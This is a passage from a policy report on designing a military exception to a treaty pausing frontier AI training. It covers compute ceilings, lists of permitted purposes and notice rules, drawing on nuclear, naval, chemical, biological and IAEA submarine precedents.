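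*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes algorithmic progress as mostly ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate fairly early. Nobody would monitor experiments below 10^22 FLOP. The military exception would also weaken the research ban, because exempt runs would be the largest experiments still under way and the best place to try a new method. The approved list should therefore apply to exempt runs too.

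A research ban would probably slow the trend, but nobody can say by how much, and states could not easily observe the result. State A would know about its own secret improvements but not about State B's. Both could obey the same FLOP ceiling but train very different models.

### A fixed ceiling or a falling one

A treaty can also lower its ceiling on a schedule that offsets the expected gains. The table compares the effect of a fixed ceiling with the reductions needed to keep the permitted capability constant.

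| Years from now | Fixed ceiling in today's FLOP, at 3× a year | Fixed ceiling in today's FLOP, at 6× a year | Constant-capability ceiling, at 3× a year | Constant-capability ceiling, at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

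If the ceiling falls by two-thirds each year, a request for 5 × 10^24 FLOP passes in the first year and fails in the second. If efficiency has tripled by then, State A can still train the same model with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the new ceiling. But if the research ban has worked and efficiency has not improved, State A can't train a model that it could have trained a year earlier, and other states are no safer as a result.

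A schedule that lowers the ceiling too slowly is still better than a fixed ceiling. If the schedule is based on a threefold gain a year and the true rate is sixfold, a run at the ceiling after two years is equivalent to 4 × 10^25 FLOP today, compared with 3.6 × 10^26 under a fixed ceiling.

The civilian limit has to fall on the same schedule. Otherwise the military ceiling drops below it during the third year, and the exception permits nothing extra. A fixed civilian limit would also loosen quickly. At a threefold gain, State A could train an equivalent of its model within 10^24 FLOP after only about 18 months, without any exception. State B's negotiators might offer that wait as an alternative to the exception.

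The strongest reason for a ceiling that falls automatically is that a fixed one would be hard to lower. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can veto a lasting change to the limits. The head of the technical body can change them alone in an emergency, but only for thirty days, which is a week less than State A's run. A state that benefits from a loose ceiling could therefore keep it loose by refusing to agree to a lower one. If the ceiling falls automatically, that state has to persuade the others to stop the fall.

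### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, set a ceiling that applied to the armed forces of both the United States and the Soviet Union. It limited every underground nuclear weapon test to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The figure was largely political. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a Soviet negotiator's account, the delegation thought other countries would not accept a limit as high as a megaton, and left the exact number to the two leaders. The negotiator expected about 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

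The two governments also saw that a state could relabel a weapon test as a civil engineering project. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the 150-kiloton limit to each "peaceful" explosion and added a 1,500-kiloton limit for a group fired together. A ceiling per model and another per year would work in much the same way.

The superpowers then argued for more than a decade about whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from the waves they sent through the ground, using a scale calibrated for the Nevada test site. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains why these estimates were too high. The deep rock under Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The main Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan lies on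 cold, solid rock that transmits it strongly, so a test there looked much larger than an equal test in Nevada.

The Carter administration began to correct for this in 1977. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objected that tests previously estimated at around 300 kilotons now counted as lawful, and presented the correction as a way to avoid challenging Moscow. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. That August, *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for geology.

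The statistics supported Evernden and Marsh. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests above it. Some estimates above the limit are unavoidable, because if a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the measurements will come out higher. Official American estimates at the time had an uncertainty factor of two, so a test that measured 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300. Newer methods could reduce the factor to about 1.5, and calibration at the Soviet site could reduce it to 1.3.

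To calibrate the measurements, the treaty's protocol required both countries to exchange geological data and details of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area. But the protocol would take effect only on ratification, and the US Senate withheld its consent partly because the measurements were so uncertain.

The two countries eventually agreed to measure tests at the test site. The American method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. This was about as accurate as seismic measurement at a calibrated site, but it required foreign staff and equipment at every test measured this way. In 1988 the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which experts from each country could assess the other's measuring methods, according to the Center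 for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. According to a document published by the Federation of American Scientists, they measured a test at the Soviet site using both the shock wave and seismic signals. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. The treaty entered into force later that year, sixteen years after it was signed.

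Both countries seem to have kept to the limit all that time, even though the treaty was not in force. The limit did less to slow the arms race, because they went on developing new types of warhead below 150 kilotons. A ceiling on military AI training would similarly leave armed forces free to improve their models in any way that stayed under it.

State B has a harder measurement problem than the United States had, because observing from outside, it could underestimate State A's run by a factor of two and a half. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that a cheat can't exploit random error, because nobody can predict its direction. But State A could exploit State B's error, because it chooses the number format and the utilisation.

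A drafter could require a joint calibration before either side can use the exception. Both sides would run a training job of known size on the exempt cluster and record how the cluster's power use relates to the FLOP performed. This requirement should apply from the first day of the treaty, so that governments can find out how well they can measure training against the ceiling before they ratify it.

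### The battleship limit of 1936

The London Naval Treaty of 1936, whose main parties were the United Kingdom, the United States and France, contains two exceptions, one with a ceiling and one without. The one with a ceiling is in Article 6, which banned new cruisers above 8,000 tons until 1943, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. A party could exceed that limit if, "in his opinion", another power's cruiser building materially affected its national security. It had to notify the other parties and give reasons, and they then gained the same right. But no cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons, so although the clause was self-judging, a doubtful claim could gain at most 2,000 tons a ship. The treaty also banned new battleships below 17,500 tons until 1943, so a government could not build an oversized cruiser and call it a small battleship.

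The main battleship limit was 35,000 tons. Article 25 released parties from it if a country outside the treaty built or authorised a larger ship. A party that wanted to depart from the limit had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. They would then consult to keep the departure as small as possible. After three months, unless they had agreed otherwise, each party could depart as far as it considered necessary, and Article 25 set no upper limit.

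The others were worried about Japan, which had not signed. In February 1938 the three governments asked it to disclose its building plans by a deadline, according to a newspaper report (*Strong Cruisers*, Papers Past). Japan refused. Its reason, according to another report (*Navy Strength*, Papers Past), was that a weaker navy cannot do without secrecy.

The Americans wanted to build larger ships but were not sure that Article 25 applied. On 8 March, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1938) admitted to his London embassy that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized foreign ship. He would have preferred Article 26, a more general clause on changed circumstances. In the end he proposed arguing that Japan's silence left the parties no choice but to believe the reports about its ships. Britain and the United States invoked Article 25 around the end of March. France held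 back, and Japanese naval officials warned that their country would have to build bigger ships in response.

The parties then had to decide whether to have any limit at all. Hull had told the embassy that the United States did not want one. US Ambassador Joseph Kennedy reported that at a meeting on 12 April the British argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. The French feared that without a limit other European navies would start building larger ships. In May Hull gave way and offered 45,000 tons as the lowest figure his government could accept. When the British pressed for less, Hull replied that they could have 45,000 tons or no limit for anyone.

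On 30 June 1938 the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. It took effect the same day, and Italy joined in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, told the House of Commons that the new limit was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the parties could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and signed a similar protocol with Germany.

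The suspicions about Japan were correct. Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, four months before Hull's admission. Navypedia's *Yamato battleships* gives the ship's standard displacement as 63,200 tonnes, far above even the new limit. The United States used its full new allowance for the *Iowa* class.

Article 25 did some good, because the parties consulted and kept a limit. But they chose the new limit after the United States had already started to leave the old one, and the country that wanted the largest ships set the figure. If the main rivals are members, as States A and B are, an AI treaty should fix the ceiling in advance, as the cruiser clause did. If a powerful state stayed outside and trained far above the ceiling, members would probably abandon a rigid limit, so the treaty would need a procedure for raising it. That procedure could require members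 to agree on a new ceiling before any of them exceeds the old one, and to produce better evidence of the outside state's training than its silence.

### Choosing a number without knowing what is dangerous

The strongest objection to a ceiling is that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, which is why Scher and colleagues set their limits low. Armed forces will treat a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP as permission to train up to 10^25. If the danger begins at 8 × 10^24, the treaty will have authorised the disaster it was meant to prevent. The nuclear negotiators of 1974 knew from decades of test results what a 150-kiloton explosion would do, but no comparable record exists for AI models more capable than today's.

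The limit on undeclared clusters is also partly a guess. According to a note to the earlier version of the draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, 16 H100-equivalents is twice the level described as clearly safe in the related book, but is probably still safe for some time. An exception without a ceiling wouldn't avoid this problem, because it would permit the dangerous level, whatever that turned out to be.

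Existing models also provide some evidence for where to set the ceiling. MIRI counts about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and none has caused the catastrophe that the pause is meant to prevent. This is only moderately reassuring, because the same amount of compute trains a more capable model as methods improve. If efficiency has tripled every year since mid-2025, a run of 10^25 FLOP in autumn 2026 is equivalent to a run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. If efficiency has instead grown sixfold every year, it is equivalent to about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

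A low ceiling with regular review is therefore the best reply to the objection. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and those results could serve as an early warning. If a model of 10^24 FLOP suddenly did what used to take 10^25, the technical body would know that efficiency had jumped tenfold and that the ceiling was ten times too high. Review would fail if the jump first occurred inside an exempt military run, and a drafter who thinks that likely has good reason to refuse the exception. Otherwise the clause could read:

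> 1. Even when it invokes an exemption, a State Party may not use more than 10^25 FLOP to create a model, counting all training of that model and of every model from which it derives.
> 2. A State Party may not use more than 10^25 FLOP for all its exempt training combined in any calendar year.
> 3. On 1 January each year, these limits and the limits on all other training fall to one third of their previous value, unless the Parties agree otherwise by consensus.
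> 4. If tests show a faster gain in training efficiency, the technical body shall lower the limits accordingly. Its decision stands until the Parties replace it by consensus.

Negotiators will probably argue most about the figure in paragraph 1, but they have more room to compromise on it than on paragraph 3, because a ceiling that starts at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and falls to a third of its previous level each year reaches 10^25 after one year and 3.3 × 10^24 after two.

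## Listing the purposes for which military training is allowed

A ceiling limits the size of an exempt model but not what a state trains it for. Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, armed forces could still train a general-purpose model the size of gpt-oss-120B and give any military reason for it. A drafter can narrow the exception by listing the purposes for which a state may invoke it.

A closed list allows a state to train only for the purposes named in the treaty. The alternative is an open phrase such as "essential security interests", which trade treaties use. Almost any training run would fit that phrase, since a government can link food supply, factory output or public opinion to its security. If State A justified a run this way, State B could object only that State A's interests were not essential, which is hard to show about another country. With a closed list, State B can check the run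 against the purposes listed.

Negotiators can't foresee every need, so defence ministries will ask for a last item such as "and similar purposes". That would make the list open-ended again. It is safer to let the parties add items later by consensus.

Inspectors can't see what a government intends to do with a model, and the government can change its plans once it has the model. A model that an army trains to summarise intercepted messages, for example, can probably also write propaganda. A list of purposes therefore restricts little unless each purpose comes with limits that inspectors can check. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons both permit work with dangerous materials for some purposes, but only the chemical treaty sets such limits.

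### Purposes and quantities in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 permits some uses of toxic chemicals because many poisons have ordinary uses. Article II treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A state that says it needs nerve agent to test gas masks may therefore hold only as much as that testing could plausibly require.

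Article II(9) permits four groups of purposes:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and "other peaceful purposes"
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not use the toxicity of chemicals as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The convention has a shorter list of permitted purposes for the most dangerous chemicals, which are in Schedule 1 and include sarin. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) describes these chemicals as having "little to no use" for permitted purposes. The convention's verification annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, allows states to use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, which rules out law enforcement. The annex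 also sets numerical limits.

| Activity with Schedule 1 chemicals | Limit |
|---|---|
| Holding them at any one time | 1 tonne per state |
| Acquiring them in a year | 1 tonne per state |
| Main production | One small-scale facility, with vessels of up to 100 litres each and 500 litres in total |
| Protective work elsewhere | One facility, up to 10 kg a year |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical work elsewhere | Up to 10 kg a year per facility |
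| The same civilian work in small laboratories | Under 100 g a year per facility, with no declaration or inspection |

The limit on vessels makes the limit on quantity easier to enforce. To produce far more than a tonne, a state would have to install larger vessels or run the plant continuously, which the annex also forbids, and inspectors could see either change. The exemption for small laboratories does not cover protective work, the purpose that most resembles a weapons programme. A medical laboratory may make 50 grams without declaring it, but a laboratory that tests gas masks may not.

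At the small-scale facility, inspectors check mainly that the state has declared its quantities correctly and stayed within one tonne. At the other declared facilities, they must also check that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody diverts the chemicals. They can check the quantities by working out how much agent a series of mask tests would use and comparing that with the amount produced, which doesn't require knowing what the government intends.

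A tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people, but it is a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of tonnes that the United States and Russia each declared when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. A limit on AI training would give less protection, because tests use up a chemical, whereas a state can copy a trained model as often as it likes.

### The dispute over law enforcement

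In October 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by filling the building with an incapacitating aerosol. According to a US State Department statement reported in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, 129 hostages died. States disagreed about whether the convention allowed such chemicals. It clearly allowed police to use tear gas, which causes brief irritation, but the disputed chemicals, such as fentanyl, act on the central nervous system and can stop a person's breathing.

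The wording supported both sides. If law enforcement "includes" riot control, it must be wider than riot control, so a government could argue that the police may use other chemicals too. Its critics could reply that the type of chemical has to fit the purpose, and that a gas that kills hostages isn't fit for rescuing them.

The limits in Schedule 1 did not apply to fentanyl, which isn't on it. States could therefore develop both the chemical and the means of spreading it, and describe the work as policing. According to the State Department, the United States had long worried that some countries were hiding offensive work this way. The US government's *Condition 10(C) Report* names Iran and Russia. As late as 2021, *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* recommended national moratoria until the convention's members settled the question.

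In OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, decided on 1 December 2021 that aerosolised use of these chemicals was inconsistent with law enforcement. They relied on the organisation's scientific advisers, who had found that the margin between a safe and a harmful dose can be very small in an aerosol. The aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently to it, and it has to work fast.

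Australia, Switzerland and the United States started the initiative, and OPCW (2021) lists 52 co-sponsors. The vote was 85 to 10, so fewer than half of the 193 members voted in favour. Russia was one of the ten opponents, and Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* points out that they may not feel bound by the decision. The decision covers only aerosols used for law enforcement, so it is narrower than the State Department's claim that the vote effectively ended the exemption. A state could still describe similar research as protective.

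The decision came 19 years after the theatre siege. If a dispute over one word in an AI treaty lasted that long, hundreds of training runs would finish before it was settled. The technical body should therefore be able to narrow the meaning of a listed purpose immediately, but should need consensus to widen it.

### Protective work under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines its ban by purpose. It bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". But it doesn't set a quantity for any of them, and it has no inspectors.

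In September 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad revealed in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* that secret US research had copied the main steps towards a biological arsenal. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy, to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The factory made about a kilogram of a bacterium similar to anthrax. In Project Clear Vision, a CIA contractor studied how well Soviet-designed bomblets would spread germs. In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain Russian scientists had made, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

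Officials said the research was a way to understand the threat, though some of them thought it tested the limits of the treaty. At a Pentagon briefing published by FAS (2001), spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said the convention allows "purely defensive" work and small quantities of a known agent. The convention does not define a small quantity, so nobody could check the projects against a numerical limit.

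The bomblets were the hardest part to justify. The convention allows germs and toxins for protective purposes, but its separate ban on means of delivery designed to use them "for hostile purposes" has no such exception. The United States could reply that it had no hostile purpose, but the argument would then depend on its intentions again.

Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that other governments reacted little. They had no inspectors to send. A few weeks earlier, the United States had rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring to the convention. According to the National Security Archive, the United States had doubts about verification and wanted to protect business secrets and research it deemed defensive. The Times reported that the protocol would have required the United States to reveal whether and where it did defensive germ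 research.

By then the convention had been in force for 26 years, and states had defensive programmes they did not want to show anyone. Something similar would probably happen if an AI treaty listed the permitted military purposes first and left inspection to a later agreement. Negotiators should therefore agree on inspection at the same time as the list.

### The MIRI draft's carve-outs and list of techniques

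The MIRI draft bases its exceptions on whether an activity is safe. Article IV(4) names a few such activities, including medical technology, but leaves the list open by also covering anything else that the Director-General, who heads the technical body, considers safe. An exception can lift the ban on a large training run, and it can also make approval the default for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

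State A could get its run approved under this article if the Director-General considered a network-repair model safe. But if States A and B had the vetoes that the draft gives the United States and China, State B would almost certainly veto the run. The article may work well for medical models, which rivals have little reason to block, but a military exception is of little use if the rival must consent to every run.

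Scher and colleagues propose a list of approved techniques for runs above 10^22 FLOP. This list is easier to check, because inspectors read the training code before the run. It covers network design, the training algorithm, data selection and generation, and how a developer divides the work among chips. It doesn't cover prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged. *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, the earlier version of the draft, has no such list.

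The rule applies to carve-outs too, but it reveals little about a training run's purpose, because the same method can train a translator or an attack tool. A drafter could make the list of permitted methods more informative by writing a shorter list for each purpose. For example, a model that interprets sonar needs to learn from labelled recordings but doesn't need reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

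### What inspectors can check

Training data are the best evidence of a model's purpose. A model trained only on sonar recordings will not learn to write software. Scher and colleagues suggest that reviewers could check training data to make sure nobody is training a model for an especially dangerous task, such as automating AI research. Such a review is fairly easy with a million sonar recordings, but much harder with trillions of words from the internet, which mix material on almost every subject.

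The data may also be secret, as State A's would be, but they become less sensitive once State A has repaired the flaws they describe. Before training, State A could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the data (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data), then show them the data several months later. To check that State A had not added other data, inspectors could rerun parts of the training, a method that Article VII of the MIRI draft already includes. They would discover a violation only after State A had the model, so these checks can deter violations but can't prevent them.

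Inspectors can test a model's range of abilities, but a model that fails a test may still have the ability. Limiting the form of a model's output is more reliable. A model that can only attach a label and a position to each radar echo can't write a computer virus, however well it was trained. The state would have to replace part of the network and train it again before it could. This limit doesn't work for a repair model, which has to write code.

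The treaty can also restrict where a state keeps and runs the model. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes. If the site can send out only a few gigabytes a day, copying the model over the network would take months. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying storage drives out.

### A sample list of purposes

With these checks, a closed list could read:

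> A State Party may invoke this Article only to train a model for:
> (a) testing an existing AI model for dangerous abilities;
> (b) finding and repairing flaws in networks that its armed forces operate;
> (c) interpreting data from military sensors;
> (d) planning military supply, maintenance and transport; or
> (e) detecting and stopping a particular attack, identified to the technical body, on its armed forces' networks.
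>
> The data, methods and amount of training must be consistent with the purpose invoked. The State Party may not use the model for any other purpose.

| Purpose | Data allowed | Output allowed | Most likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Testing models | Tasks that reveal the ability in question | Test results | Building a dangerous model to study it |
| (b) Repairing networks | Code and settings of the state's own networks, and records of known flaws | Reports of flaws, and repairs | Attacking other networks |
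| (c) Sensors | Labelled recordings | Labels and positions | Aiming weapons |
| (d) Logistics | Records of stocks, vehicles and routes | Forecasts and schedules | Training a general planner |
| (e) A particular attack | Samples and traces of that attack | Alerts and blocking rules | Using a trivial or staged attack as a pretext |

Testing a model usually means running it, which the pause allows. Testers need to train a model only when they want to know what abilities somebody else could add. They might train one to attack power grids to see how hard that is to do. Such a test creates the capability it studies, as in Project Bacchus, where the agency built a germ factory to find out whether others could build one. The pause already lets testers train an existing model with up to 10^23 FLOP if inspectors approve. That is probably enough for most such tests, so a drafter could leave out purpose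 (a).

Sensor models are easy to check because their data and output are narrow. Whether using them to aim missiles counts as abuse depends on the treaty's purpose. If the only purpose is to prevent a loss of control over AI, a model that labels radar echoes is among the least dangerous military models, even when it guides weapons. But if State B joined mainly to keep State A's armed forces from pulling ahead, it will want the list to exclude targeting, or at least to give its own forces the same right.

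A logistics model that forecasts demand for spare parts learns from a modest amount of numerical data, so a request for 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train one would suggest that the state had another purpose. A ministry could also abuse the exception by training an assistant to read orders and write plans in ordinary language. Such an assistant needs a general language model, which could plan much more than deliveries. The restriction to forecasts and schedules would exclude it.

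Most sensor and logistics models would probably fit within the civilian limit of 10^24 FLOP. This weakens the case for a purpose list, because the purposes that inspectors can check most easily are the ones that least need an exemption. Armed forces will mostly want large runs for models that read and write text or code, and those models are general by nature.

Purpose (e) resembles Project Jefferson, which concerned one known strain. A state would have to give the date of the attack and the systems affected, and hand over a sample of the attacker's code. This is more precise than "cyber defence", but armed forces probably face some kind of attack every day, so a state could always name one. The clause should therefore require serious damage, such as the loss of a command system. A state could still stage an attack. If State B was the attacker and the technical body shared what it received,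 State B would learn how much State A had discovered. The purpose might not be worth these difficulties, since a training run of several weeks would finish too late to stop an attack already under way.

### State A's repair model

State A's request falls under purpose (b). Its amount of training, however, does not fit the data that this purpose allows. A common approximation relates the size of a run to the size of the model and its data:

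training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Developers often train models on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would train a model with about 200 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens. If a line of code contains ten tokens, even a billion lines of military software would supply only 10 billion tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

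State A could answer that the other 99.75% is necessary because a model needs broad knowledge of language and programming before it can repair anything. This is largely true, but it also means State B is right to expect a general-purpose model. State A could also point out that reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation on few examples, since the model generates its own attempts, but this works well only if the model is already fairly capable.

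State A should therefore start from a model that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss-120B, and use the exception only for training in network repair. A reasonable limit for this training might be 10^24 FLOP. This is ten times what the pause allows for post-training, so State A would still need the exception, but its cluster could finish in about a week. Including the original training, the total would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the ceiling. State B could download the same starting model and study its general abilities. State A might fear that somebody had planted hidden behaviour in a public model, but it could reduce that risk by choosing one from a developer it trusts.

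These terms address State B's suspicion about a general-purpose model, but not its fear that State A will use the model to attack. To repair a flaw, the model has to find it, show that an attacker could use it, write a correction and confirm that the attack no longer works. An attacker needs only the first two steps. Restricting the model to State A's own networks does not help much either, because both states probably use some of the same operating systems and network equipment, and so share any flaws in them.

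State A could keep the model at the declared site and bring it copies of the software to examine, so that only reports and repairs leave the site. Limiting outgoing data would make the model hard to remove, but the instructions for an attack may be as short as a repair and could leave the same way.

A duty to report flaws would do more. If State A had to tell software makers about every flaw it found in products that others also use, the makers could fix those flaws for everyone, including State B. State A would need some time to repair its own networks first, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Flaws in software that only State A's forces use could stay secret, since State B doesn't run that software. State A might still hold back a few valuable flaws. Inspectors could look for unreported flaws by comparing the model's records with the reports, but only if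 State A let them see the records.

Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI systems can carry out attacks before other AI systems have secured all critical infrastructure. This supports State A's request, because its networks need repair during that period, but it also supports State B's fear, because a repair model is one of the systems that could attack. A duty to report flaws benefits both states, so it seems better to allow the run on these terms than to refuse it. The treaty could add them to purpose (b):

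> For purpose (b), the State Party shall:
> 1. start from a model that existed before this Treaty and that every Party can obtain;
> 2. use no more than 10^24 FLOP of further training;
> 3. run the model only at the declared site, on copies of software that its armed forces use; and
> 4. if others also use the software, report each flaw in it to its maker within 60 days.

State A will probably resist paragraph 4 most strongly, because intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret to use in their own operations. If State A refused only that paragraph, State B would have some evidence that State A wanted the model for attack as well as repair.

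## Requiring notice and reasons for each use

State B can hold State A to a ceiling and a list of purposes only if it knows that State A is relying on the exception. The treaty therefore has to specify when a state must announce an exempt run, who receives the announcement, what it contains, and what happens if a state trains without making one. The closest precedent is a clause on submarine fuel in the standard agreement for nuclear inspections.

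### Submarine fuel under paragraph 14

The NPT forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons, but lets them use nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering submarines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects these states to check that no material goes into weapons. The committee its board set up to write the standard inspection agreement worked from a note by the Director General that already dealt with such military uses, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. The result was paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153.

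A state that wants to use inspected material in a submarine has to go through these steps:

1. It informs the IAEA of the activity. It must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into weapons while normal inspection is suspended.
2. It agrees an arrangement with the IAEA that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which normal inspection stops.
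3. It keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and of any exports.
4. Normal inspection resumes as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedure and reporting, and "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The state has to say what it is doing and how much material it is using, but not why it needs a submarine. That makes sense under the NPT, which doesn't ban submarines. By contrast, an exempt training run would be illegal without the exception, so the case for requiring a justification is stronger in an AI treaty.

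Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, calls the paragraph a loophole. Rauf (2025) argues in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that once normal inspection stops, the IAEA loses its continuous record of where the material is, and a state could divert some of it. The same would happen with chips. If inspectors left State A's cluster for 37 days, they could count the chips when they returned but could not tell what the chips had trained. A military exception should therefore change what inspectors may see during the run, but never suspend monitoring altogether.

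### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

No state has yet completed the steps in paragraph 14, though Australia, Brazil and South Korea are trying. The clause is Article 14 in the Australian and South Korean inspection agreements, and Article 13 in Brazil's joint agreement with Argentina.

| State | Planned fuel | Formal notice to the IAEA | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Low-enriched uranium | December 2021 | In talks |
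| Australia | Weapons-grade uranium from its allies | March 2023 | In talks |
| South Korea | Uranium enriched up to 20%, made into fuel at home | September 2026 | First consultation held in October |

Australia announced its plan in September 2021 as part of AUKUS, a partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. The IAEA (2024) records that Australia asked 18 months later to begin negotiating an arrangement. *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Australia and the IAEA were still discussing how to treat the new facilities, including the accounting unit in which inspectors track material in and out. By then, inspectors had visited sites in Australia and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work.

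Brazil gave notice in December 2021, according to a report by the IAEA (2024), and submitted its first proposal for special procedures in May 2022 (Brazil (2022)). Senior inspectors have since visited the relevant facilities. Brazil (2026) told the NPT's members that the procedures must assure the IAEA that nobody diverts material, while protecting sensitive technology. Jornal do Comércio's *Licença permite construção de casco de pressão do primeiro submarino* (2026) reported on 1 December that Brazil had licensed construction of the submarine's pressure hull, and Naval News' *Brazil’s nuclear submarine program advances with new contract for Naval Group* gives the delivery date as 2034 or later. Building a hull uses no nuclear material, so Brazil is not breaking the agreement, but each year of construction makes it harder for anyone to refuse the arrangement.

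South Korea's case shows how states can disagree about when a plan is firm enough to announce. The United States approved the project in November 2025. Three months later, Rauf (2026) argued that South Korea already had a legal duty to report its early plans and did not appear to have done so. South Korea formally asked for talks in September 2026. In its first report on the programme, the IAEA nevertheless found that the country had met its reporting obligations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. An AI treaty can avoid this argument by counting the notice period back from the first day of training, which inspectors can observe, rather than forward from a government's decision.

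The submarine talks can be slow because the vessels take a decade or more to build. Brazil has been negotiating for almost five years, about 48 times the length of State A's training run. An AI exemption that needed a separately negotiated arrangement would be useless to State A, and its defence ministry would probably go ahead without one. The drafters should negotiate the form of the notice and the inspection terms once, as an annex to the treaty, so that a state invoking the exemption later only has to fill in the form.

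### What China objects to

China objects to the AUKUS submarines and to the IAEA's handling of them. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on Nuclear Submarine Cooperation* (2023) argues that the project goes against the object and purpose of the NPT. In a later statement, the ministry objects in particular to nuclear-armed states transferring reactors and large amounts of weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons.

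China's ambassador, Li Song, told the IAEA board on 18 November 2026 that the board and all member states should decide how the IAEA monitors South Korea's fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. According to Mayhew, AUKUS's opponents mainly want a special committee of the board to negotiate a model arrangement. The disagreement extends beyond the rivals. Indonesia convened a meeting in July 2024 because NPT members held such divergent views on naval reactors (Delaflora Cassol and Revill, 2025).

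The AUKUS partners reply that the IAEA may negotiate with each state directly and in confidence. In the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 7* (2026), they call China's repeated agenda item politically motivated and say that the finished arrangement will go to the board "for appropriate action". They repeated this in September in the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). "Appropriate action" could mean that the board would have to approve the arrangement or that it could simply take note of it. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) welcomed the information Australia had provided. In November 2026 the board had separate agenda items on Australia, Brazil and South Korea, and another on the AUKUS transfers, according to ПРАЙМ's *Сессия Совета управляющих МАГАТЭ начнется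 в Вене в среду* (2026).

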